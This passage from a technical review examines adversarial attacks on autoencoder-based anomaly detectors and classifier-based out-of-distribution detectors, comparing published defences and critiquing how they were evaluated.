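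Other checks are more reassuring and suggest that the results aren't a simple case of useless gradients. Iterative attacks did more damage than single-step ones, white-box attacks did more than black-box ones, and attacks without a size limit reduced the AUROC to zero on all five datasets. Adding more PGD steps made little difference. The sigmoid could still shrink gradients for some inputs, the kind of weakness that GRILL exploits.

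VQ-VAE also restricts the latent space, by replacing each vector in the code with the nearest of a few learned vectors (only four in the MNIST version). This replacement has no useful gradient, so Lo and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and ran PGD through the imitation. Under this attack, VQ-VAE had an AUROC of 0.542 on MNIST and 0.588 on Fashion-MNIST. When they attacked PrincipaLS through a similar imitation, its AUROC was 0.816 on MNIST and 0.755 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.706 and 0.613 when they used exact gradients. The imitation made the attack on PrincipaLS weaker, so the VQ-VAE scores are probably too high as well.

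A more dangerous attack on PrincipaLS might start from the eight numbers in its latent code. For a given anomaly, the attacker could search for the eight values whose decoded image is closest to it, then alter the anomaly so that it resembles that image and encodes to those values. Searching over eight numbers takes little enough computation to repeat from many starting points. The defender could also use this search to check whether the restricted decoder can still produce some anomalies, which the published attacks do not test directly.

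### Training codes to stay put

ARAE restricts how the encoder responds to changes instead of restricting which codes may reach the decoder. For each training image, it searches for the small alteration that moves the latent code furthest, and then penalises that movement. The extra part of its objective is essentially

$$\min_{g}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert$$

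Its designers mainly wanted to detect ordinary anomalies better. They expected an encoder that ignores small changes to learn more meaningful features, and so make the autoencoder less able to reconstruct arbitrary inputs. Their security test altered only normal images, and it maximised the distance from the reconstruction to the original image rather than to the altered one.

When Lo and colleagues attacked both classes with their stronger objective, ARAE's AUROC was 0.133 on MNIST, 0.262 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.087 on CIFAR-10. These scores are two to three times the plain autoencoder's, so stable codes gave some protection, but too little to be useful. Adding ordinary adversarial training raised ARAE's AUROC on MNIST to 0.341, slightly below the 0.357 that the plain autoencoder reached with the same training.

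This is expected, because shifting the latent code is a weak way to attack reconstruction error. On unaltered images, ARAE did only slightly better than the plain autoencoder, scoring 0.965 against 0.964 on MNIST and 0.578 against 0.550 on CIFAR-10.

### Adjusting the code at test time

Goodge and colleagues considered the encoder the unstable part of the detector and designed APAE, the approximate projection autoencoder, to correct its output. Let M be the set of images that the decoder can produce. An ideal detector would reconstruct each input x as the closest image in M and use the distance between them, d(x, M), as the score. If an attacker moves x by at most ε, the image closest to the original input is at most d(x, M) + ε from the altered one, so the score can rise by at most ε. Swapping the two inputs in this argument shows that the score can also fall by at most ε.

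Finding the closest image exactly is too hard for a deep decoder, so APAE approximates it. It starts from the encoder's code z and takes gradient steps that reduce the reconstruction error:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha\,\nabla_z\lVert x-h(z_t)\rVert$$

APAE also divides each feature's error by that feature's median error, so that features that are always hard to reconstruct do not dominate the score. This weighting is meant to improve accuracy rather than security, but Goodge and colleagues present the full method as improving both.

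The guarantee helps less against evasion than it appears to. The encoder's own code is one of the candidates, so the best code's error is never higher than that of the encoder's code. Leaving the feature weights aside, APAE therefore never raises an anomaly's score. It helps to catch disguised anomalies only if it lowers the scores of normal inputs by more than it lowers theirs, which would allow a lower threshold. An ordinary autoencoder's error under attack already has the same lower bound, d(x, M) − ε, because its reconstruction is also in M.

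The projection should be better at preventing false alarms, since an attack on the encoder can no longer ruin the reconstruction of a normal input. But Goodge and colleagues altered only the anomalies, so their test did not measure this. Lo and colleagues altered both classes and found little protection:

| Dataset | Undefended, PGD | APAE, PGD | APAE, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.051 | 0.104 | 0.925 |
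| Fashion-MNIST | 0.088 | 0.174 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.552 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.621 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.510 |

The two evaluations are compatible because Goodge and colleagues tested only evasion, on industrial sensor data, while Lo and colleagues used images and an attacker who could also cause false alarms. Lo and colleagues also compared attacks on one class at a time, but they did not include APAE in that comparison, so they did not repeat APAE's original test.

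Even an exact projection would not guarantee a good result on the images. A change of 25/255 in each of 1,024 pixels has a length of 3.1. The attack could raise a normal image's error and lower an anomaly's by that much each, which is enough to reverse the ranking of any pair whose errors were less than 6.3 apart. With the approximation, the attacker may also steer the gradient steps so that they stop at a poor reconstruction. The approximation is also slow, with APAE processing about 4,000 CIFAR-10 images a second, compared with 15,600 for PrincipaLS and 18,000 without a defence.

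### Later tests of both defences

Most later tests come from researchers promoting a rival method, who have a reason to choose conditions that suit it. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that APAE and PrincipaLS achieve some robustness but judged their accuracy on unaltered images "far from satisfactory". *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) attacked both with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Its own method, ZARND, did much better. ZARND doesn't reconstruct the input, but measures how close it is to normal examples in the features of a network already trained to resist attacks.

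Another detector, *RODEO* (2025), trains on artificial anomalies that it adapts to the normal data. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal, it had an AUROC of 0.874 without an attack, 0.702 under 1,000-step PGD and 0.693 under AutoAttack. PrincipaLS had 0.577 without an attack and 0.246 under an attack with far fewer steps. The two experiments used different networks, so the gap doesn't measure the value of any single component, but it does show that a robust detector can do better on CIFAR-10 than PrincipaLS did. Artificial anomalies also provide examples of disguised anomalies, which Lo and colleagues' adversarial training lacked.

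### A compact latent space with a second autoencoder

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Regularized Generative Dual Adversarial Network For Abnormal Detection*, wanted every point in the latent space to decode to a normal image, so that a detector trained on images of the digit 8 would output an 8 for any input. Their system has two autoencoders. The first also trains against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the autoencoder's reconstructions from real images. The second learns to reconstruct real images well and the first one's outputs badly. At test time, an input passes through both in turn, and the anomaly score is the total absolute difference between the final image and the input.

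The latent regulariser has two opposing terms. One rewards mutual information between an image and its code, so the code should identify the image it came from. The other is the VAE's KL penalty. In principle, the KL penalty keeps the codes compact and the mutual information term prevents them from collapsing, because a code that did not depend on its image would have no mutual information with it.

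The ablation suggests the regulariser contributes little. The first column of results is for unfamiliar MNIST digits, and the second is for altered images of stop signs.

| Components | MNIST, AUROC | Stop signs, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | 0.510 | 0.194 |
| One autoencoder and discriminator | 0.531 | 0.403 |
| Two autoencoders and discriminator | 0.972 | 0.894 |
| All of these and the latent regulariser | 0.985 | 0.921 |

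Nearly all of the improvement comes with the second autoencoder, while the regulariser adds 0.013 and 0.027. The gain with the second autoencoder is hard to interpret because the single-autoencoder baseline is so weak. Its AUROC was 0.510, whereas Lo and colleagues' plain autoencoder reached 0.964 on a similar MNIST task, so the baseline had probably not trained properly. Chen and colleagues mention that training against a discriminator is unstable and that the second autoencoder steadies it, which would explain much of the gain.

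In the stop-sign test, Chen and colleagues trained their detector on ordinary stop signs and used signs altered by four standard attacks on classifiers as the anomalies. The detector's AUROC was between 0.844 and 0.905 for the four attacks, compared with between 0.367 and 0.791 for a convolutional autoencoder. This is useful for flagging classifier inputs that somebody may have tampered with. But the attacks did not try to lower the anomaly score, so the test does not measure how well the detector would resist evasion by an attacker who knew about it.

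### Anomalies in the training data

All of these defences assume that the training data are clean. If the data contain anomalies, the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct them too. Bouman and Heskes cite four studies of this problem and call the resulting detector unusable. In one of the four, *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) use a latent prior to find the anomalies and remove them during training.

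Beggel and colleagues first trained a plain autoencoder on MNIST images, of which 95% were 0s and 5% were 2s. The error on the 0s fell quickly at first because there were so many of them, but by the end of training the network reconstructed both digits about equally well. They explain this by the size of the gradients. Suppose each image's gradient is proportional to its remaining error, which is 0.01 for each of 95 normal images and 0.5 for each of five anomalies. The normal images then contribute 0.95 in total and the anomalies 2.5, so the anomalies mostly determine what the network learns next. Stopping training early avoids this but leaves the normal images poorly reconstructed.

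Their remedy uses an adversarial autoencoder with a code of two numbers and a Gaussian prior. Rare images tend to get codes in the thinly populated outer regions of the prior, where a standard outlier detector can find them. Training has three phases:

1. Train on all images with equal weight for 500 passes through the data.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the codes, and give the roughly 2% of images outside it a weight of zero. Train for another 100 passes, and repeat the whole phase ten times.
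3. Take the rejected images with the largest reconstruction errors, about a fifth of them, and give them a negative weight. Training now raises their errors instead of lowering them.

The finished detector flags an input if its reconstruction error is too high or its code is too improbable under the prior. The table gives balanced accuracy for test anomalies of the same kind as those in the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies flagged and the share of normal images accepted.

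| Normal and anomalous class | Anomalies in training | Plain autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0s and 2s | 1% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0s and 2s | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| T-shirts and boots | 1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| T-shirts and boots | 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| T-shirts and pullovers | 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| T-shirts and pullovers | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

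With 5% contamination, rejection was more than 30% better than with the plain autoencoder for digits, and about 30% better than with the adversarial autoencoder for pullovers.

Contamination probably doesn't explain the plain autoencoder's poor results. At 0.1% contamination, the training set contained only about six anomalies, yet accuracy was no better than at 1%. The autoencoder was also just as inaccurate on kinds of anomaly that were absent from training, scoring 0.69 on other digits at 1% contamination. If it had failed because it learned to reconstruct 2s, it should have done better on those digits.

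A more likely cause is overfitting. The threshold was the 90th percentile of the errors on the training images, and with longer training the detector raised more false alarms on new normal images. A threshold set on separate validation data might have removed much of the gap. The adversarial autoencoder also had a much smaller code, trained for less time and used two scores instead of one, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the prior alone.

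The comparison between the last two columns is fairer because both use the same network. Rejection helps most with pullovers, which look most like T-shirts. But the gain is almost as large with six contaminating images as with ten times as many, so it may come partly from the third phase. That phase trains the network to reconstruct unusual images badly, whether or not they are anomalies. If every round rejects 2% of the remaining images, ten rounds remove about 18% of the data, and a fifth of the removed images have negative weights. At 0.1% contamination, nearly all of these must be normal images.

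None of this contamination was deliberate. An attacker who can add training examples would choose ones whose codes lie near the centre of the prior, where the boundary would not exclude them. Beggel and colleagues did not test this attack. Simpler detectors are known to be vulnerable to contamination. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* notes that attackers can shift the decision boundary of a PCA detector by contaminating its data.

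Autoencoders may be harder to poison in some settings. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied a detector that keeps retraining on new readings from an industrial plant, which could let an attacker gradually shift what it classifies as normal. Algorithms designed to generate such poison failed for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment testbed. This result is encouraging for physical systems, where many readings must stay consistent with each other, but it comes from one dataset, and a stronger algorithm might succeed. The detector also did not restrict the latent space, so the study does not show whether a prior would make poisoning harder or give the attacker a convenient target.

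### Separating the restriction from adversarial training

PrincipaLS is the only one of these defences with enough published ablations to estimate how much the latent restriction contributes to security. On MNIST under PGD, Lo and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.051 with no defence and 0.357 with adversarial training. Adding the first projection raised it to 0.566, and adding the second raised it to 0.706. The corresponding AUROCs are 0.088, 0.368, 0.499 and 0.613 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.034, 0.145, 0.215 and 0.246 on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, adversarial training and the latent restriction each account for about half of the total gain.

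That division depends on the order, because the white-box results do not include PrincipaLS without adversarial training. The restriction might work equally well alone, or it might need training on altered images to find directions that an attacker cannot easily exploit. The black-box results do include all four combinations:

| Dataset | Neither | Adversarial training only | PrincipaLS only | Both |
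|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.907 | 0.866 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.562 | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.332 | 0.333 |

Here the latent-space restriction provides all of the benefit, and adversarial training has no effect or does harm. An engineer who worries mainly about attackers without access to the model would do better to use PrincipaLS alone.

The restriction also overlaps with other kinds of latent regularisation. When adversarial training was already in place, adding PrincipaLS raised the AUROC under PGD on Fashion-MNIST by 0.245 for the plain autoencoder, but by only 0.066 for the VAE and 0.087 for the adversarial autoencoder. With PrincipaLS added, all seven detectors that Lo and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.599 and 0.629. A prior and a projection therefore seem to provide some of the same robustness, with the projection providing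 more.

Compression alone may provide much of that defence. The next table shows results on MNIST as PrincipaLS passes more numbers to the decoder, with adversarial training throughout. The last row uses only the first projection.

| Numbers that reach the decoder | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.549 |
| 4 | 0.951 | 0.681 |
| 8 | 0.973 | 0.706 |
| 12 | 0.973 | 0.667 |
| 16 | 0.968 | 0.566 |

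Keeping more channel directions has a similar effect. With 64 directions instead of one, the AUROC under PGD falls from 0.706 to 0.557, while the AUROC without an attack barely changes. Choosing the number of directions by AUROC on unaltered images would therefore miss most of the difference in robustness.

The plain autoencoder in these comparisons passes thousands of numbers to its decoder, so it differs from PrincipaLS in the size of its bottleneck as well as in the use of learned principal directions. The comparisons don't include an ordinary autoencoder with an eight-number code and the same adversarial training, which would separate these two effects. If that autoencoder also scored about 0.7 under PGD, the projections would be helping only by making the code small.

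## Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors that use classifier embeddings

When normal data come in labelled classes, engineers can use a classifier as the detector, without a decoder. The classifier turns an image into an embedding, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer, and then into one number per class, called a logit. A detector can use either the embedding or the logits, but it has no reconstruction to compare with the image. It therefore shares a weakness with latent scores, because two inputs with the same embedding get the same verdict.

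### Confidence, distance and the class label

The simplest score of this kind, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the classifier's confidence. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

and the detector flags an image if the largest probability is too low. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94, while logits of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.40, so a threshold of 0.8 flags only the second image. Other detectors measure the Mahalanobis distance from the embedding to the nearest class mean.

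An attack on the class label alters a normal image so that the classifier assigns it to another class. If it succeeds, the classifier's confidence is often as high as before, and the detector still accepts the image. An attack on the detector does not need to change the label. It lowers the confidence of a normal image to cause a false alarm, or raises any one logit of an OOD image to hide it. With a hundred classes, the attacker therefore has a hundred logits to choose from when hiding an image. In the example, raising the first logit of the flagged image from 1 to 4 increases the confidence to 0.93.

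Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, ran a label attack on CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 1/255 and passed the results to nine detectors. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked images, compared with about 5% of unaltered images. This is the right outcome, because a slightly altered image still shows the same object, so label attacks are a poor test of a detector.

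*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) directly compares attacks on the label with attacks on the detection score. It tests them on OSAD, a defence that its inventors had evaluated only against label attacks. Attacking the label lowered the classifier's accuracy to 41.9% and left the detector with an AUROC of 0.813. Attacking the detection score left the accuracy at 77.7% and lowered the AUROC to 0.544.

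### The 2020 evaluation

Chen and colleagues attacked five common detectors with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. The attack pushed the class probabilities towards equality for normal images and towards a single class for OOD images. Against the Mahalanobis detector, it followed the gradient of the distance score.

ODIN divides the logits by a large constant and, before scoring each image, alters it slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which in practice rises more for normal images than for OOD ones. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to a large collection of unrelated images. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six sets of OOD images, with either CIFAR-10 or traffic signs as the normal data.

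| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | Traffic signs, no attack | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.985 | 0.733 |
| ODIN | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.988 | 0.754 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.983 | 0.705 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.343 | 0.999 | 0.972 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the false positive rate of the best detector, outlier exposure with ODIN, from 4.17% to 99.02%. Normal inputs are the positive class in this field, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts, and the rate is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. The attack lowers the confidence of normal images, which forces that threshold down a long way, and it also raises the confidence of OOD images. An attacker who could alter only the OOD images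 would do less damage.

ODIN's advantage over plain confidence may be partly an artefact of the attack, which followed the ordinary softmax probabilities and ignored both of ODIN's extra steps. The attack on the Mahalanobis detector also ignored the step in which that detector alters the input. Attacks that included these steps might have lowered the scores further.

Chen and colleagues then proposed ALOE, which trains the classifier on attacked normal images and attacked outliers together. In their ablation, training on attacked normal images alone gave an AUROC of 0.667 under attack. Adding unaltered outliers raised it to 0.784, and attacking the outliers as well raised it to 0.913. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ALOE reached only 0.612.

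### The 2022 re-evaluation

Azizmalayeri and colleagues raised the attack limit from 1/255, which is very small, to 8/255, the usual limit for classifiers on CIFAR-10, and retrained the defences for it. Their attack was end to end, meaning it followed gradients from the detection score to the pixels. They attacked the normal images, the OOD images, or both. The results are averages over eight OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

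| Detector | No attack | Normal only | OOD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ordinary classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector with the best AUROC on unaltered images fell to an AUROC of zero when the attack altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. ALOE, which had reached 0.913 at the smaller perturbation limit, did worse than guessing. Its training still had some benefit, since its AUROC stayed above 0.5 when the attacker could alter only one of the two kinds of image.

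Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed their own defence, ATD. It trains a discriminator to separate normal from OOD embeddings, using embeddings from a classifier trained to resist label attacks. A generator trained to deceive the discriminator supplies artificial embeddings, and a set of food photographs supplies real outliers. During training, an attack alters the normal images and the food photographs, but not the generated embeddings.

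ATD's performance under attack depends most on its robust embedding. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced that embedding with one from an ordinary classifier, the AUROC under attack fell from 0.693 to 0.029. When they kept the robust embedding but trained the discriminator without attacks, the AUROC fell to 0.511. They attacked ATD with ten times as many steps as the other detectors, so the comparison did not favour ATD.

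### Embeddings that return to a stable point

An attacker who moves an image's embedding only slightly might still change the verdict if the image lies near the detector's boundary. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, try to undo such movements with a method called AROS. It treats the embedding as the starting point z(0) of a moving particle whose speed and direction depend on its position:

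$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z)$$

A neural network learns h, and the detector scores the particle's position at time 5. A point where h is zero is an equilibrium, because a particle there does not move. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if particles that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it.

In one dimension, h(z) = −2(z − 3) has a stable equilibrium at 3. By time 5, a disturbance of 0.5 shrinks to 0.5e^(−10), or about 0.00002. But this h moves every starting point towards 3, so the detector could not tell inputs apart, which is a form of feature collapse. The method therefore needs separate equilibria for normal and OOD embeddings.

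A system with two stable equilibria must have a border between the areas they attract. For example, h(z) = z − z³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1 and a border at 0. A particle that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998 by time 5. If an attack moves the start to −0.1, the particle reaches −0.998, so a change of 0.2 has grown to almost 2. Stability therefore removes disturbances near an equilibrium and magnifies those that cross the border. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that a small enough disturbance dies out, but it doesn't give a bound on how small the disturbance must be.

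AROS has three stages:

1. Train a classifier on attacked normal images, then remove its last layer to obtain the embedding.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class's embeddings and draw points from its improbable outer regions to serve as artificial OOD embeddings.
3. Train h and a final two-class layer to separate the two groups. The loss also rewards small values of h at the training embeddings, so that they lie near equilibria, and a Jacobian of h that makes those equilibria stable.

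The final layer's weights must be orthonormal, which prevents the layer from stretching distances and is meant to keep the two groups' equilibria apart. No stage uses real outliers.

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a negative real part. To achieve this, AROS relies on a theorem about matrices whose diagonal entries are negative and larger in size than the sum of the other entries in their row. The published loss does not quite enforce that condition. It adds the shortfall over all rows, so a very good row can compensate for a bad one. The matrix

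$$\begin{pmatrix}-10&3\\4&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

does well on the total, but it has an eigenvalue of about 0.18, and disturbances in that direction grow. Another term, as printed, rewards positive diagonal entries, the opposite of what Mirzaei and Mathis intend. This is probably a misprint, because they report that training made the real parts negative.

### What the AROS results show

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both normal and OOD images with 1,000 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the results of removing or replacing one component at a time.

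| Version | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, no attack | Attacked | ImageNet against textures, no attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.783 | 0.692 |
| Ordinary loss instead of the stability loss | 0.814 | 0.176 | 0.764 | 0.188 |
| Embedding from an ordinary classifier | 0.901 | 0.567 | 0.819 | 0.360 |
| Ordinary final layer | 0.856 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 0.607 |
| Random noise as artificial OOD embeddings | 0.853 | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.674 |
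| Food photographs added | 0.904 | 0.816 | 0.792 | 0.704 |

At face value, these results are the best evidence for stable embeddings. Removing the stability loss lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 0.625, far more than any other change did. The attack lowered the full method's score by only 0.081, although the method's third stage did not train on attacked images.

The AUROC of 0.567 for the version with the ordinary classifier is a reason for doubt, because it suggests that the attack missed changes that would have lowered the score further. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can usually move an ordinary classifier's embedding a long way. If the embedding of an OOD image matches that of a normal one, the rest of the detector gives both images the same result, however stable it is. Under attack, ATD scored 0.029 with ordinary embeddings, and the Mahalanobis detector on a large ordinary classifier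 scored zero.

Stability itself could cause this failure. Near a stable equilibrium, the final position hardly depends on the starting point, so the gradient that PGD needs shrinks along with the disturbance. In the example with two equilibria, the gradient is about 0.00005 for a particle starting at 1 and about 150 for one starting at the border. If the shrinkage is uneven, PGD could miss the best direction, as in the autoencoders that GRILL attacked.

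Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, studied a stabilised classifier similar to the network in AROS and traced most of its apparent robustness to the numerical solver for its equation. The solver disrupted PGD's gradients, but an attack that needs no gradients still succeeded. AROS uses a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver, which belongs to the same family as the solver in that study.

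Some of the other tests are reassuring. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to 0.789, and an automated variant that adjusts its search to the model reduced it to 0.764. With the perturbation limit doubled to 16/255, white-box PGD reduced the AUROC to 0.703, while three attacks transferred from other models left it between 0.823 and 0.847. This suggests that PGD's gradients were at least partly informative.

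But all of these white-box attacks targeted the final score. A better test would skip the equation and alter an OOD image until its embedding matches that of a normal image. The gradient would then pass only through the classifier, which isn't designed to shrink it. Running the same attack on the version with ordinary embeddings would show how much of its 0.567 reflects real robustness.

### Flat loss surfaces and smooth embeddings

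Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, smooth something else. Their method, SaGD, looks for network weights where the training loss is flat, so that small changes to the weights barely raise it. With θ for the weights, sharpness-aware training minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\rho\rVert\le r}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\rho)$$

whereas the smoothness that limits an attacker concerns changes to the input:

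$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\lVert g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_\theta(x)\rVert$$

A model can have a loss surface that is flat with respect to its weights and an embedding that is steep with respect to its input. Suppose the embedding is a single number, the product of one weight and one input. If the weight is 100 and the input is 0.1, the embedding is 10. Raising the weight by 1 increases the embedding only to 10.1, but raising the input by 0.1 increases it to 20.

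There is some connection, since changing a layer's input has the same effect as a suitable change to its weights. In the example, though, the equivalent weight change is 100, far outside the small neighbourhood that sharpness-aware training considers.

Training on attacked images makes the loss surface rugged, which can prevent the network from converging to good embeddings. Li and colleagues' method, SaGD, combines adversarial training with sharpness-aware training to flatten the surface. It arranges the embeddings in two curved spaces: a hypersphere, where each class clusters around its own direction, and a hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchies. An image's anomaly score is the distance from its embedding to the k-th nearest normal embedding.

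With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, SaGD had an average AUROC of 0.958 over six OOD datasets without an attack, and between 0.930 and 0.958 under five attacks with a limit of 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.873 without an attack and 0.881 under PGD.

An attack on the detection score should not raise the AUROC, because the attacker could always leave the images unchanged. Increasing the number of steps in a stronger version of PGD from 100 to 1,000 also raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.942 to 0.945. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers and probably targeted the class label. If so, SaGD's results show only that label attacks have little effect on its detector, which is also true of detectors that fail when their detection score is attacked directly.

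The results for ATD support this reading. In tests by Li and colleagues, ATD's AUROC fell from 0.942 without an attack to 0.796 under PGD, but only to 0.924 under another attack. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD's score directly, the AUROC fell to 0.693. When they attacked only the label, it stayed at 0.918.

Even taken at face value, the ablation suggests that the flat loss surface has only a small effect. The table averages results on CIFAR-10 over the five attacks and the case without an attack. The last two columns give the share of OOD images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal images.

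| Training | AUROC, hypersphere only | AUROC, both spaces | Missed, hypersphere only | Missed, both spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.784 | 0.795 | 65.2% | 69.1% |
| Sharpness-aware only | 0.790 | 0.804 | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial only | 0.870 | 0.945 | 57.5% | 32.4% |
| Sharpness-aware and adversarial | 0.914 | 0.948 | 47.9% | 27.7% |

Flattening the loss surface without adversarial training hardly changes the AUROC and increases the share of missed images. Combined with adversarial training, flattening raises the AUROC by 0.044 in the network with the hypersphere alone, but by only 0.003 in the two-space network. Adversarial training raises the AUROC by 0.150 in the two-space network. A flat loss surface therefore seems to help adversarial training converge, but it provides little protection by itself.

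Performance also depended heavily on the type of attack used in training. SaGD trains on the Jitter attack, which adds noise to the attacker's objective. When Li and colleagues trained on PGD instead, the AUROC was 0.603 on unaltered images and 0.952 on images altered by a single-step attack. That detector had apparently learned to respond to traces of the attack, so a detector can score well under one attack and still fail on ordinary images.

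### Training objectives and outliers

HALO, by Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, has no equation for stabilising embeddings and does not flatten the loss surface. It trains for a stable output on normal images and outliers. Its loss for an outlier x is

$$D_{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,u\right)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}D_{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)$$

where p(x) is the vector of class probabilities and u gives every class the same probability. The first part lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers, and the second keeps an attack from changing the probabilities. For normal images, HALO replaces the first part with the usual classification loss.

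HALO also adds helper examples, which are normal images altered twice as far as the limit allows. Each is given the label that an ordinary classifier assigns to the image altered within the limit. These examples make the network less likely to stay constant over a larger area than the defence requires, which would lower its accuracy on unaltered images.

The second part of the loss comes from TRADES, an older classifier defence that applies this part only to normal images. Comparing the two methods gives a rough idea of what stability contributes without outliers. The table shows averages over the six OOD datasets that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

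| Method | No attack | Normal only | OOD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

Training on outliers without attacking them provides no protection. TRADES reaches 0.461 without any outliers, so keeping the output stable around normal images helps. HALO adds the attacked outliers and the helper examples, and scores 0.157 higher than TRADES under attack and 0.191 higher on unaltered images.

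HALO's lead over ATD depends partly on the training data. The original ATD used an embedding trained with many extra images, but the comparison in the table left those images out. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave the extra images to both methods, the averages with both kinds of image attacked were 0.608 for HALO and 0.591 for ATD. A score of 0.959 on handwritten digits raised ATD's average considerably. On the other five datasets, HALO led by an average of 0.073.

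Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested HALO with a gradient-free attack and with attacks transferred from ATD, and both did less damage than PGD. The main limit is the difficulty of the normal data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, none of the methods they tested had an AUROC above 0.5 when the attack altered both kinds of image.

*RODEO* focuses on the artificial outliers used in training. It generates them with a diffusion model and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, then trains on attacked versions of them. Mirzaei and Mathis retested it under their own attack. The next table compares the methods on a hard pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with images from both attacked.

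| Method | Tested by | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | Mirzaei and Mathis | 0.788 | 0.161 |
| ATD | Mirzaei and Mathis | 0.820 | 0.371 |
| *RODEO* | Mirzaei and Mathis | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| AROS | Mirzaei and Mathis | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| ALOE | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 0.738 | 0.319 |
| ATD | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 0.801 | 0.350 |
| HALO | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 0.834 | 0.489 |

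ALOE's score under attack was twice as high in one study as in the other, so small differences between the studies mean little. AROS's lead of more than 0.3 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it varies with the task. When Mirzaei and Mathis split the CIFAR-10 classes into normal and OOD groups, AROS scored 0.695 under attack and *RODEO* scored 0.627. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and pictures of rooms and buildings as the OOD images, *RODEO* scored 0.851 and AROS 0.824.

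AROS also scored 0.670 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, where HALO and competing methods stayed below 0.5. Either stable embeddings solve a problem that training directly on attacks does not, or the attack on AROS was too weak. Until someone runs the embedding attack described above, HALO's lower scores are the safer estimate of what such a defence can achieve.

### What provable detection guarantees

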